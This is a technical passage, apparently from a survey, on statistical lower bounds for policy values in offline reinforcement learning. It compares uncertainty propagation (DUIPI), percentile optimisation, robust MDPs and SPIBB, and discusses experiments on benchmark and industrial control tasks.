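| 300 | 98.8% | 96.3% |

The failures in the top row are the records with three identical, favourable outcomes, which have zero variance. In the other rows, the same uncertainty about the same probability gives more protection than stated for a reward and less for a cost.

The covariances that DUIPI drops cause a separate error, which lowered the guarantee by more than ten percentage points in the self-loop example. With errors like those in RiverSwim, the percentage is meaningless. The best defence of DUIPI is that one can use it only to find a policy, then compute that policy's lower value with the full covariance or a sample of models.

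### Rare disasters and the normal distribution

Given enough data, the estimated values of a fixed policy are approximately normal. Mannor and colleagues derive this from a central limit theorem, and a statistical test on their 250 catalogue estimates found no significant departure from normality. But each of those estimates used hundreds of thousands of observations, and the tail of a distribution becomes normal last.

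An example by Behzadian and colleagues isolates the problem. A single action leads to one of three final outcomes, which pay 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior for their probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the bad outcome has an expected probability of about 5%. The value is linear in the probabilities and nothing happens afterwards, so the first-order rule with all covariances is exact here. It gives a mean of 0.190 and a standard deviation of 0.057. The exact distribution of the value is also easy to calculate, and the two give these bounds:

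| Intended probability | Lower value | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.143 | 0.153 |
| 99% | 0.058 | −0.007 |

At 80% the lower value is slightly too cautious. At 99% it is 0.058, a clear profit, while the exact bound is a small loss. The true value has a 3.6% chance of falling below 0.058, more than three times the intended 1%. This happens because the probability of the bad outcome may be well above 5% but cannot be below 0%, which gives the value a long tail on the side of losses.

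The lower value can be needlessly low when the distribution of values has a long upper tail. After three lucky hard runs of the pump, and with α = 0.625, the lower value of running hard forever at ξ = 2 is −1.7. But the first step gives a reward of 2 whatever happens next, so the true value cannot be below 2. Under the exact posterior, the value is above 3.3 with probability 97.7%.

A user who doesn't trust the normal distribution can fall back on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with the stated mean and standard deviation. It guarantees a probability of at least ξ²/(1 + ξ²):

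| ξ | Normal distribution | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 80% |
| 2.33 | 99.0% | 84% |

Guaranteeing 99% this way would require ξ to be almost 10. With a penalty that large, few policies would score well unless they were close to the behaviour best covered by the data.

### Choosing the policy from the same data

Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. For an action chosen in advance, the true value exceeds the lower value at ξ = 2 in 97.7% of data sets. A policy picks the action with the highest lower value, so the bound holds for its choice only if none of the ten estimates is more than two standard deviations too high. This has a probability of 0.977 to the tenth power, or 79%.

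This is the optimizer's curse again. Subtracting the penalty removes the advantage of actions with large errors, but not the advantage of an action that was luckier than others with the same standard deviation. Mannor and colleagues state that their formulas for bias and variance don't apply to a policy chosen by optimising on the same data. For the catalogue firm, they optimised the mailing policy on 1% of the records and then evaluated it on the rest. The estimate from the 1% sample was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59 per customer, or roughly $2.10. The best policy's real advantage over the firm's existing one was about $5, so that estimate would have overstated the gain considerably.

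Bayesian analysis avoids the problem if the posterior is exact. Given the data, the chosen policy and its lower bound are fixed and only the model is uncertain, so the posterior probability that the policy's true value exceeds the bound does not depend on how many candidates the user chose from. Suppose the true values of the ten actions vary around a known mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior reflects this. Each action's posterior mean then lies halfway between its estimate and the common mean, and its posterior standard deviation is 0.71. This correction lowers the highest estimate the most, and that action's true value still exceeds its lower value at ξ = 2 with a probability of 97.7%.

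The protection therefore comes from the prior. If the ten true values are equal but the prior allows for very large differences, the prior hardly corrects the estimates and the frequentist figure falls back towards 79%. DUIPI with a Dirichlet prior gains some of the protection, but its posterior for the value is only approximate because it linearises the value and drops covariances, so the Bayesian argument doesn't directly apply to its output.

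The frequentist remedy, as Mannor and colleagues propose, is to split the data, using one part to choose the policy and the other to compute its lower value. They note that using more data to choose the policy improves it but leaves less for the check, which loosens the bound. They suggest choosing the split by experiment. With a few hundred recorded transitions, neither part may be large enough.

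### One state and action at a time

Schneegass and colleagues' definition of a certain-optimal policy places "for all states and actions" outside the probability. Each lower value therefore holds with probability *F*(ξ), but the probability that they all hold at once may be lower. The canoeing benchmark's 10 × 10 river has 500 state-action pairs, so at ξ = 2 the expected number of false lower values is about 11, even if every other assumption is correct.

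To make all 500 bounds hold at once with a probability of 97.7%, one can divide the permitted 2.3% failure probability equally among them. Each bound may then fail with a probability of 0.0046%, which requires ξ = 3.9. A smaller ξ works when the errors are positively correlated, as they are when many states lead to the same uncertain region. In the extreme case, all the bounds hold or fail together, and ξ = 2 is enough.

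Often the lower bounds don't all need to hold at once. If the plant always starts in the same state, its owner needs a guarantee only for that state's value. If it starts in one of several states, the average of their lower values is a safe lower bound on their average value, for the same reason that mixing actions never raises the penalty. A joint guarantee is needed if an operator may hand over control in any state and wants to rely on the bound there, or if a proof works backwards through the states, as the proof for pessimistic value iteration does.

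### Percentile optimisation

The lower value approximates a target that one can define without any normal distribution. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed in 2007 to look for the policy with the highest bound that its value exceeds with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\;y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{M}\big(V^\pi_M(s_0)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

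Here *M* is a model drawn from the posterior and $V^\pi_M(s_0)$ is the policy's value in that model. The best *y* for a given policy is the δ-quantile of its value, known in finance as the value at risk. With δ = 0.5 the criterion maximises the median, and with δ = 0 the worst case. The criterion doesn't measure how far the value falls below *y* in the remaining share δ of the models, so two policies with the same *y* can differ greatly in their worst outcomes.

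Calculating *y* for an existing policy is easy. For a probability of 97.7%, it is roughly the 23rd-lowest of the policy's values across 1,000 models sampled with Hans's method. This calculation keeps every covariance and doesn't need the first-order approximation or a normal distribution, so the main remaining sources of doubt are the prior and the Markov assumption. The sampling error in the probability is about half a percentage point. If the user has already compared policies on one sample, *y* should be calculated from a new one, because the comparison favours policies that happened to do well in the first.

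Finding the best policy is much harder. Mannor (2007) reports in *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty* that the problem is NP-hard even when the transition probabilities are known, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The later journal article, *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010), distinguishes forms of uncertainty that can be handled efficiently from others that are highly intractable.

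The most useful tractable case has known transition probabilities and normally distributed errors in the rewards. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, μ the vector of estimated rewards, Θ their covariance matrix and $q(s)$ the probability of starting in *s*. The problem becomes

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\;\mu^{\mathsf T}x-F^{-1}(1-\delta)\sqrt{x^{\mathsf T}\Theta x}$$

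$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x(s,a)=q(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for all }s$$

The objective is the lower value with $\xi=F^{-1}(1-\delta)$. The constraint makes the visits consistent with the transition probabilities, and dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total visits to *s* gives the policy's action probabilities. Standard solvers for second-order cone programmes, a class of convex problems, find the optimum if δ is at most one half. In the earlier machine example, where the transitions are known, the best policy at ξ = 1 keeps the machine 44% of the time and has a lower value of 8.04, compared with 8.00 for selling at once. The full-matrix method calculates the correct standard deviation for any given policy in this example, and only its search for the best policy is approximate.

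When the transition probabilities are uncertain too, Delage and Mannor maximise a second-order approximation of the average value over the posterior. The gap to the percentile optimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the smallest count. Mannor reported in 2007 that solvers could handle about 1,000 states. The second-order objective corrects the centre of the distribution for nonlinearity but doesn't penalise its spread. This is allowable because the spread shrinks at the same rate as the permitted gap. Uncertainty propagation keeps the spread but ignores the shift of the centre. With moderate amounts of data the spread is larger than the shift, which favours propagation, though no comparable theorem bounds how far its policy is from the optimum.

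The certain-optimal policy is also supposed to have the highest bound in every state at once, but such a policy may not exist. Suppose two regions, Y and Z, each have an estimated value of 10 with an independent standard deviation of 2, and the controller can choose which to enter from state X. One starting state leads to X or directly to Y with equal probability, and another leads to X or directly to Z with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, a controller that starts in the first starting state should choose Z in X, because spreading its prospects over both regions raises the lower value at ξ = 1 from 8.0 to 8.6. From the second, it should choose Y for the same reason. The best choice in X under the percentile criterion can therefore depend on where the run began, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every state. Delage and Mannor's formulation avoids this conflict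 by fixing the starting state or its distribution. The joint iteration has no such input, so the user can't specify which start matters.

### A high value is not yet an improvement

All these bounds concern the value of the new policy alone. Safe policy improvement requires the new policy to be at least about as good as the behaviour policy, and we can judge that from a lower value of 16 only if we know the behaviour policy's value. If the operators' policy has a value of 15, the new policy is probably better, but if it has a value of 19, we can't tell from the bound which policy is better.

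The operators' value is usually the easier one to estimate, since the record contains their actual returns and no model is necessary. Comparing a lower bound for the new policy with an upper bound for the old one is then valid, if one adds the two probabilities of failure. It is also wasteful, because the same errors in the model affect both policies. Suppose the new policy has an estimated value of 20 and the old one 19, each with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the two errors is 0.95. At ξ = 2 the separate bounds are 16 and 23, which settle nothing. The difference, however, has a standard deviation of only

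$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2-2\cdot 0.95\cdot 2\cdot 2}=0.63$$

and its lower bound is 1 − 1.26 = −0.26. The new policy is therefore at most 0.26 worse with a probability of 97.7%, which is enough for a margin of ζ = 0.3.

The first-order rule can supply this standard deviation directly. Let $g_\pi$ and $g_b$ be the slopes of the two policies' starting values with respect to all estimated probabilities and rewards, and *C* the covariance matrix of those estimates. Then

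$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V^\pi-\hat V^{\pi_b}\big)\approx(g_\pi-g_b)\,C\,(g_\pi-g_b)^{\mathsf T}$$

Where the two policies behave alike and lead to the same future, the slopes cancel. This is why methods such as SPIBB, which copy the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce, can give guarantees about the difference. DUIPI does not keep covariances, so it would treat the two errors in the example as independent. The difference would then have a standard deviation of 2.83 and a lower bound of −4.7.

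Testing whether a finished policy is an improvement is much easier than finding the policy with the best guaranteed improvement. Scholl and colleagues cite a proof by Petrik and co-workers that maximising the worst-case improvement over a set of plausible models is NP-hard, even when the set limits each state-action pair separately. RaMDP began as an approximation to that problem.

A complete procedure also needs a rule for when the test fails, and the natural choice is to keep the behaviour policy. Harm is then possible only if the test passes by mistake, which has probability at most δ. For the pump after three lucky hard runs, with α = 0.625 and gentle running treated as known to be safe, the posterior probability that constant hard running beats the operators' policy is about 55%. A user who requires 95% would therefore keep the operators' policy.

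## Why robust methods guarantee more, and what that costs

The 55% calculated for the pump depends on the prior as well as the data. Robust methods replace the prior with an ambiguity set, a collection of models built to contain the true one with a stated probability. They then solve a robust MDP, in which each policy is scored by its lowest value across the models in the set.

### From counts to a guaranteed value

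*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives the argument for the case where rewards are known. Each row of the transition matrix holds the transition probabilities for one state and action. The proof treats the rows one at a time, then combines them.

1. A concentration inequality limits the error in each row. If the row rests on *n* recorded transitions, the absolute errors of its relative frequencies add up to more than ψ with probability at most $2^{|S|}e^{-n\psi^2/2}$, whatever the true probabilities are.
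2. The chance that at least one row exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the rows' separate chances. This is the union bound. Allowing each of the |*S*||*A*| rows a failure probability of δ/(|*S*||*A*|) gives the radius

$$\psi(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

3. The ambiguity set consists of all models whose rows lie within these radii of the recorded frequencies. It contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ.
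4. The robust Bellman update takes the worst row in the set for each action and then the best action:

$$\hat V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{\|p-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1\le\psi(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\hat V(s')\big]$$

5. If the true row is in the set, the minimum is at most what the true row would give. The argument that makes pessimistic value iteration a lower bound then applies here too, so the robust values never exceed the policy's true values.

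If the true model is in the set, the bound holds for every policy and every state at once. It therefore also holds for the policy that the algorithm picks from the same data, so the optimizer's curse needs no separate correction.

The minimum is easy to compute by moving a total probability of ψ/2 from the best next states to the worst one. For the pump, with δ = 0.05, the radius after three hard steps is 1.96, so under the worst model running hard breaks the pump 98% of the time. After 200 gentle steps the radius is 0.24, so under the worst model even running gently breaks it 12% of the time. Running hard forever then has a robust value of 2.0, and running gently forever has a robust value of 4.8. The policy therefore runs the pump gently, even without a prior and although all three hard trials went well. But the guaranteed 4.8 is less than half the true value of 10, and raising the guarantee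 to 9 would take about 19,000 gentle steps.

Knowing which transitions are possible helps a great deal. Galesloot and colleagues assume this knowledge and give each possible transition its own interval, with a half-width from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all transitions. If the engineers know that gentle running cannot break the pump, gentle running has only one possible outcome and its robust value is exactly 10. Inferring the possible transitions from the data is dangerous. In their experiments, Petrik and Russell shrink the sets by treating every unrecorded transition as impossible. After three hard steps without a breakdown, that would rule out a breakdown and restore the value of 20.

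### Premises dropped and assumptions kept

The robust argument does without the premises behind the probability that Schneegass and colleagues attach to ξ:

| Premise of the propagated bound | Why the robust bound does not need it |
|---|---|
| Correct input variances, often from a prior | The radius depends only on the counts |
| Values linear in the probabilities | The minimum uses each model's actual value |
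| Normally distributed errors | The inequality holds for any transition probabilities |
| Known covariances | The union bound holds for any dependence between rows |
| A policy chosen without the same data | One event covers all policies |
| One state and action at a time | The same event covers all states |

Three assumptions remain. First, the next states recorded for a row must be independent draws from its true probabilities, though the behaviour policy can be anything. The inequality also treats the number of draws as fixed, but in a running plant that number depends on earlier outcomes. A proof can cover every possible count at once, but this makes the logarithm in the radius larger. Second, if the rewards are unknown, the user has to know their range, because any finite record could miss a rare loss of unlimited size. Third, the state must include everything that affects the next step.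 For example, if it omits the age of a pump that wears out, no radius is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) extends the guarantee to general state spaces, including continuous ones. The proof assumes that a radius can be chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired probability. The first three steps establish this for a finite table, but proving it is the hard part in a continuous space.

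### Every row at its worst

The set above is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one row does not limit the worst case in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives a check for the form of rectangularity that separates states, which is that no unknown parameter may affect the transitions out of two different states. A robot on an icy floor fails this check if a single unknown probability of slipping applies across the whole floor. A rectangular set nevertheless allows that probability to be high in states where slipping hurts and low in states where it would help.

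Even when the errors are independent, they are very unlikely to all be unfavourable at once. Suppose a value depends on 25 rows, each contributing an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The table shows how much to subtract for a 95% guarantee.

| Method | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| 5% quantile of the total error | 8.2σ |
| Worst case in a joint region for all 25 errors | 31σ |
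| Separate limit for each row, with a union bound | 72σ |

The bottom figure is for the case where all 25 errors reach their limits at once. Each error has a 0.2% chance of exceeding its limit, so the probability of this is about one in 10⁶⁷. The joint region excludes such combinations but still subtracts almost four times too much, because its guarantee holds for every possible weighting of the errors, and so for every policy, while the first figure's guarantee holds only for the value in question.

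Joint regions arise naturally from statistics. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives the example of confidence regions based on the likelihood of the whole record, which tie all the transition probabilities together. Such regions are hard to use because, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating a policy's worst-case value for an arbitrary set is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that non-rectangular sets have no robust Bellman update that shrinks the remaining error on every pass, so value iteration can't be used. Rectangularity makes the problem solvable but the results more pessimistic.

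Some sets are a compromise between the two. An *s*-rectangular set separates the states but can link the actions within a state, and an *r*-rectangular set builds all rows from a few shared uncertain components. When rows share a parameter, Engelen and colleagues pool the records. If the same probability of slipping applies to 100 state-action pairs with 50 records each, the pooled estimate uses 5,000 records and its radius is a tenth as large. The engineer has to know that the parameter is shared, because the counts alone are not enough to establish it.

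Computing time is less of a drawback for robust methods than it used to be. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports robust updates 10 to 430 times faster than with the commercial solver CPLEX, for ambiguity sets that limit the sum of absolute errors.

The amount of data needed is harder to reduce. Because of the term $2^{|S|}$, the number of records needed per row grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the total number of records grows roughly with the square of the number of states. With 25 states, five actions and δ = 0.05, a radius of 0.1 takes about 5,000 records in every row. Even then, the bound is not tight. If the best and worst next states differ in value by 10 and γ is 0.95, each update loses up to 0.475, and the losses can add up to 9.5 over time. Petrik and Russell show that a radius with $|S|$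 in place of $2^{|S|}$ suffices if the ranking of the states by value is known in advance, which would cut the 5,000 to about 2,200.

The test for improvement that bounds the two policies separately adds further pessimism. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that when model errors are large, even the behaviour policy can fail this test when compared with itself. Comparing both policies in the same model avoids this problem but is NP-hard. They therefore propose treating the behaviour policy's own transitions as known, because most of the data come from them.

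### Smaller sets from a posterior

A Bayesian can use the posterior to choose the radius. Petrik and Russel draw models from the posterior and, for each row, find the smallest radius around the average that contains all but a share δ/(|*S*||*A*|) of them. An informative prior can make these credible sets much smaller than those from the concentration inequality, but the guarantee again depends on the prior.

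Credible sets are still larger than necessary, as the earlier action with final outcomes of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 shows. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) obtains an 80% credible set with a radius of 0.277 for this action. Most of that radius reflects uncertainty about how probability divides between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the action's value because both outcomes are 0.25. But the robust calculation can apply the whole radius to the bad outcome and raise its probability from 5% to almost 19%. The guaranteed value is then about 0.02, whereas the exact 80% bound is 0.15.

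Petrik and Russell trace the excess to two unnecessary requirements: a credible set protects every possible assignment of values to the next states, and every policy. The proof needs the inequality in step 5 only for the values that the algorithm finally computes. Their method RSVF, "robustification with sensible value functions", therefore starts with one set of values, builds an ambiguity set just large enough to protect them, and solves the robust MDP. If the resulting values are not protected, it enlarges the ambiguity set to also cover them and repeats. The loop may never end, in which case one can use credible sets for the rows that still fail.

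They tested this on a single update with five next states worth 1 to 5 and an intended failure rate of 5%. The bounds from concentration inequalities and credible sets never failed in 200 simulated data sets, which suggests they were too low. RSVF's bounds failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On RiverSwim and a model of population growth, however, none of the robust bounds failed, including RSVF's. Fitting each row's set to the right values does not reduce the pessimism that comes from combining many rows.

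Lobo and colleagues go further and dispense with the set. Their update takes a low quantile, the value at risk, of the action's one-step result across the posterior:

$$\hat V(s)=\max_a\;\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma\hat V(s')\big)\Big]$$

With α = δ/|*S*|, the values computed for a given policy are lower bounds in all states at once, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Implementing this only requires sampling transition probabilities, computing the sum for each sample, and taking the α-quantile of the results.

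If the posterior is normal, the quantile is the mean minus $F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ standard deviations. The subtracted term is a local penalty like the one in the section on pessimistic updates, and it uses the same local transition variance as the full-matrix method. At δ = 0.05, the theorem sets the number of standard deviations to 2.88 for 25 states and 3.89 for 1,000 states.

Raising a next state's value never lowers the exact quantile, because probabilities cannot be negative, and Lobo and colleagues use this fact to prove convergence. The normal formula lacks this property because a normal distribution allows negative probabilities. When a good outcome is rare, raising its value can increase the penalty more than the mean, which lowers the formula's result. The Bernstein penalty can also grow faster than the mean when its two terms are added.

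How much smaller these sets are depends on the number of possible next states. In the limit of large data, any credible set must be larger than the set implied by the value-at-risk update in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{|S|-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{F^{-1}(1-\alpha)}$$

where the numerator contains a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. At α = 0.05 the factor is 3.7 for 25 next states and 6.7 for 100, and it grows with the square root of their number.

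Lobo and colleagues compared the methods on RiverSwim, on an inventory problem with 30 states, and on a pest control problem with 50 states. They scored each policy by the 5% quantile of its expected return over models held out from training.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, sampled | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Value at risk, normal formula | 67.3 | 453 | −4,570 |
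| Credible sets | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Credible sets with optimised weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

On RiverSwim, the methods differ little except for the Hoeffding sets. On the inventory problem, those sets were so pessimistic that the policy earned nothing. The normal formula did about as well as sampling in these three columns, but on a version of pest control with a different number of posterior samples it scored −4,006, against −3,102 for sampling. A "soft-robust" method without a guarantee scored 461 on inventory, beating both, and did better on some problems when the required confidence was only 70%. The held-back models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiment assumes the prior is right.

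Lobo and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their value-at-risk update is that it ignores correlations between the rows. The update therefore removes only the waste within each row, and it would still subtract the full 72σ for the 25 independent errors above.

More recent work extends these Bayesian updates. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies one risk measure to the random outcomes and another to the posterior over transition probabilities, so its update can guard against both unlucky outcomes and a wrong model. It also proves that the combined update converges. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) uses credible sets while data are still being collected. It holds the sets fixed during each round of planning and proves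 that the worst-case value is a lower bound on the true value whenever the sets contain the true model.

### A comparison on the river

Scholl and colleagues compared DUIPI's bound with a proven one on the 25-state version of the canoeing benchmark. The behaviour policy had a value of 29.5, and γ was 0.95. They repeated every experiment 10,000 times with new data each time and chose the settings so that each bound should hold in at least 99% of runs, which for DUIPI means ξ = 2.33.

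The rival has the unwieldy name Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB. It limits how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy, and counts each change in an action's probability more heavily the less data there are on that action. The weighted changes in a state may add up to at most ε. The policy must also choose actions whose recorded returns are on average at least as good as the behaviour policy's. With returns of at most 40 in size after centring, the guaranteed loss is at most

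$$\frac{\varepsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{0.01\cdot 40}{1-0.95}=8$$

so the bound is 29.5 − 8 = 21.5, whatever the data. In the table, "worst 1%" is the average value of the policies from the worst 1% of runs, and the rival uses its better, variance-based version.

| Recorded steps | DUIPI's bound | DUIPI, worst 1% | Rival's bound | Rival, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.2 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.6 |
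| 10,000 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 |
| 50,000 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 30.3 |
| 100,000 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 30.9 |
| 500,000 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 21.5 | 33.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 35.4 |

All the bounds held in all runs. Up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI only reproduced the behaviour policy without its random actions. At 100,000 steps, its bound only reached the behaviour policy's value. Of the lengths tested, 500,000 steps was the shortest at which it certified an improvement, with an average of 4,000 records per state-action pair.

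The rival's bound stays at 21.5 because its user fixes the permitted loss in advance, but more data still allow it to change the policy further. With 4,000 records for each of two actions, the Hoeffding version may move about seven percentage points of probability from one to the other. DUIPI instead chooses a policy and then computes its bound. Halving ε would have raised the rival's bound to 25.5, but its worst 1% at a million steps would have fallen from 35.4 to 33.2. The rival's bound also requires the behaviour policy's true value, which Scholl and colleagues could calculate from the known river but an operator would have to estimate.

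SPIBB was not in the comparison because its threshold was out of reach. Its guarantee requires

$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

records of an action in a state before the policy may change there. With a largest value of 20, a margin of ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 2.07 million. Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is the result for δ = 0.95. In this experiment the behaviour policy took each of its less favoured actions 4% of the time. If it visited all 25 states equally often, two million records of such an action would take more than a billion steps.

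Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, lowered that threshold without changing the algorithm. They break an action with many possible next states into a chain of yes-or-no questions: did it lead to the first state, and if not, did it lead to the second? Each question has only two outcomes, so the term $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the proof. The existing records already contain the answers. For the river, the threshold falls to about 1.18 million, and a sharper limit on the error of a yes-or-no frequency lowers it to roughly 870,000. Wienhöft and colleagues still call such numbers infeasible in practice.

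### Why the weaker argument gave the tighter bound

A proven bound must hold for the worst system that fits its assumptions, and most systems are far from the worst. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 80 but have a standard deviation of only 10. To bound the average return of 125 state-action pairs at once with 99% probability, we subtract $174/\sqrt n$ from each estimate, using Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. If we assume a normal distribution and bound only a single pair, we subtract $23/\sqrt n$. The proven bound therefore needs about 56 times as much data for the same precision.

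The rival's variance-based version closes part of this gap while keeping the same guarantee. It uses an inequality by Maurer and Pontil that takes account of the observed spread of the returns. At a million steps, its worst 1% averaged 35.4, compared with 32.1 for the Hoeffding version. However, the guarantee requires independent returns, and returns measured along one continuous run overlap unless the chosen visits are far apart.

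DUIPI's bound was tighter, and it also failed less often than its stated rate of 1%. At that rate, about 100 of the 10,000 runs would have failed. None did, so the true rate for this river is very probably below 0.03%. The most likely reason is that DUIPI's treatment of the transition probabilities exaggerates uncertainty when all values are large and positive, as they are on the river. For two equally likely outcomes worth 38 and 34, DUIPI gives a transition standard deviation of $25.5/\sqrt n$, but the correct figure is $2/\sqrt n$. An error of that size can more than offset the effect of the covariances that DUIPI leaves out.

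As before, this error depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Subtracting 1.8 from every reward lowers every value by 36. The two outcomes are then worth +2 and −2, and DUIPI's figure drops to $1.4/\sqrt n$, below the correct one. The bound could then fail much more often on the same river and data. The 10,000 runs varied the data but not the river or its rewards, so they could not test for this. They also provide no evidence about systems like RiverSwim, where the rough calculation made DUIPI's standard deviation hundreds of times too small. Under the same shift in rewards, a robust bound would fall by exactly 36, as the true value does.

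## What the experiments show

The exploration tests on RiverSwim and Trap used a negative ξ. With a positive ξ, most experiments measure the reward that cautious policies obtain on the true system, not how often their lower values hold. In the earliest of these experiments, caution unexpectedly raised the average reward as well as protecting against bad outcomes.

### Archery, 2008

Schneegass and colleagues first tried the full-matrix method on an artificial archery task. The target has 25 fields, and the state is the field the archer is aiming at. The archer can move the aim in four directions or shoot, and a shot from the middle field is the most likely to hit. In the harder version, a move has a 25% chance of turning into a different action. The data came from short episodes of random behaviour, which rarely explored the edge of the target.

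The table shows the average reward in the harder version over 50 trials, with relative frequencies as the estimates. The best possible policy earns 0.31.

| Observations | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
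| 2,500 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

With 1,000 observations and ξ = 1, the policy earned more than ordinary value iteration did with 2,500. The result was similar in the version with reliable moves, where the best possible reward is 0.5. The policy earned 0.45 with 1,000 observations and ξ = 2, compared with 0.44 for 2,500 observations and no caution.

Caution raised the average reward, although one would expect it to lower the average in exchange for fewer disasters. Schneegass and colleagues explain the gain by what they call the border phenomenon. Random behaviour leaves a large fringe of states with only a few observations each. Most of these states are bad, but a few look excellent by luck, and ordinary value iteration produces a policy that heads for those few.

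Suppose shots from the middle hit half the time and the record contains 50 of them. The estimated hit rate is then about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Ten fields at the edge each have a true hit rate of 0.2 and three recorded shots. The chance that at least one of them has two or three recorded hits, and so looks better than the middle, is 67%. A field with two hits in three shots has an estimated rate of 0.67, but its standard deviation is 0.33. At ξ = 1 its lower value is 0.33, against 0.43 for the middle, so the cautious policy shoots from the middle. It still chooses an edge field if all three recorded shots there hit, because relative frequencies then give a variance of zero. The chance of this in at least one of the ten fields is 8%.

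Zero variances may also explain the collapse at ξ = 5. With 25 fields and five actions, 1,000 observations average about eight per state-action pair. Four hits in eight shots from the middle have a standard deviation of 0.19, which makes the lower value 0.5 − 0.94 = −0.44. If a miss earns no reward, a field where every recorded shot missed has zero variance and a lower value of exactly zero. The policy then prefers a shot that always missed in the data to one that hit half the time.

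### Gas turbine control, 2008

Schneegass and colleagues expected the same phenomenon in industrial data, because operators collect most of it in regions where the plant already runs well. They tested this on a gas turbine problem whose state they had reduced to four numbers. They divided the range of each number into four, five or six intervals, which gave grids of 256, 625 and 1,296 states. They computed each policy from 10,000 observations, and the rewards are again averages over 50 trials with relative frequencies.

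| Grid | ξ = 0 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 2 | ξ = 3 | ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (256 states) | 0.736 | 0.770 | 0.815 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Medium (625 states) | 0.751 | 0.784 | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Fine (1,296 states) | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

Caution raised the reward by 16% on the coarse grid, which was the worst of the three grids without caution and the best at ξ = 5. The coarse grid has about 39 observations per state, compared with about eight on the fine grid, so its standard deviations are smaller and it needs a larger ξ to produce the same penalty.

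A Dirichlet prior with α = 1 did almost as well on the coarse grid, with 0.851 at ξ = 3, but reached only 0.787 and 0.800 on the other two grids. On the fine grid, this prior adds 1,296 imaginary observations to every state-action pair, which far outnumber the real ones.

The existing reference controller earned 0.53. With 100,000 observations, three other learning methods that used the same grids, including a version of Q-learning, earned between 0.657 and 0.745, and three neural-network methods earned between 0.851 and 0.861. The best cautious policy matched the neural-network methods with a tenth of the data.

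The figure of 0.855 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 42 combinations of grid, prior and ξ, and Schneegass and colleagues give no standard errors. But the reward on the coarse grid rises at every step from ξ = 0 to ξ = 5, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They tried no larger ξ, so the best setting may be higher. Under a normal distribution, ξ = 5 would mean a confidence of 99.99997%, which is more than a turbine policy needs. Here ξ served as a setting to tune for average reward.

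### The Wet-Chicken river, 2009

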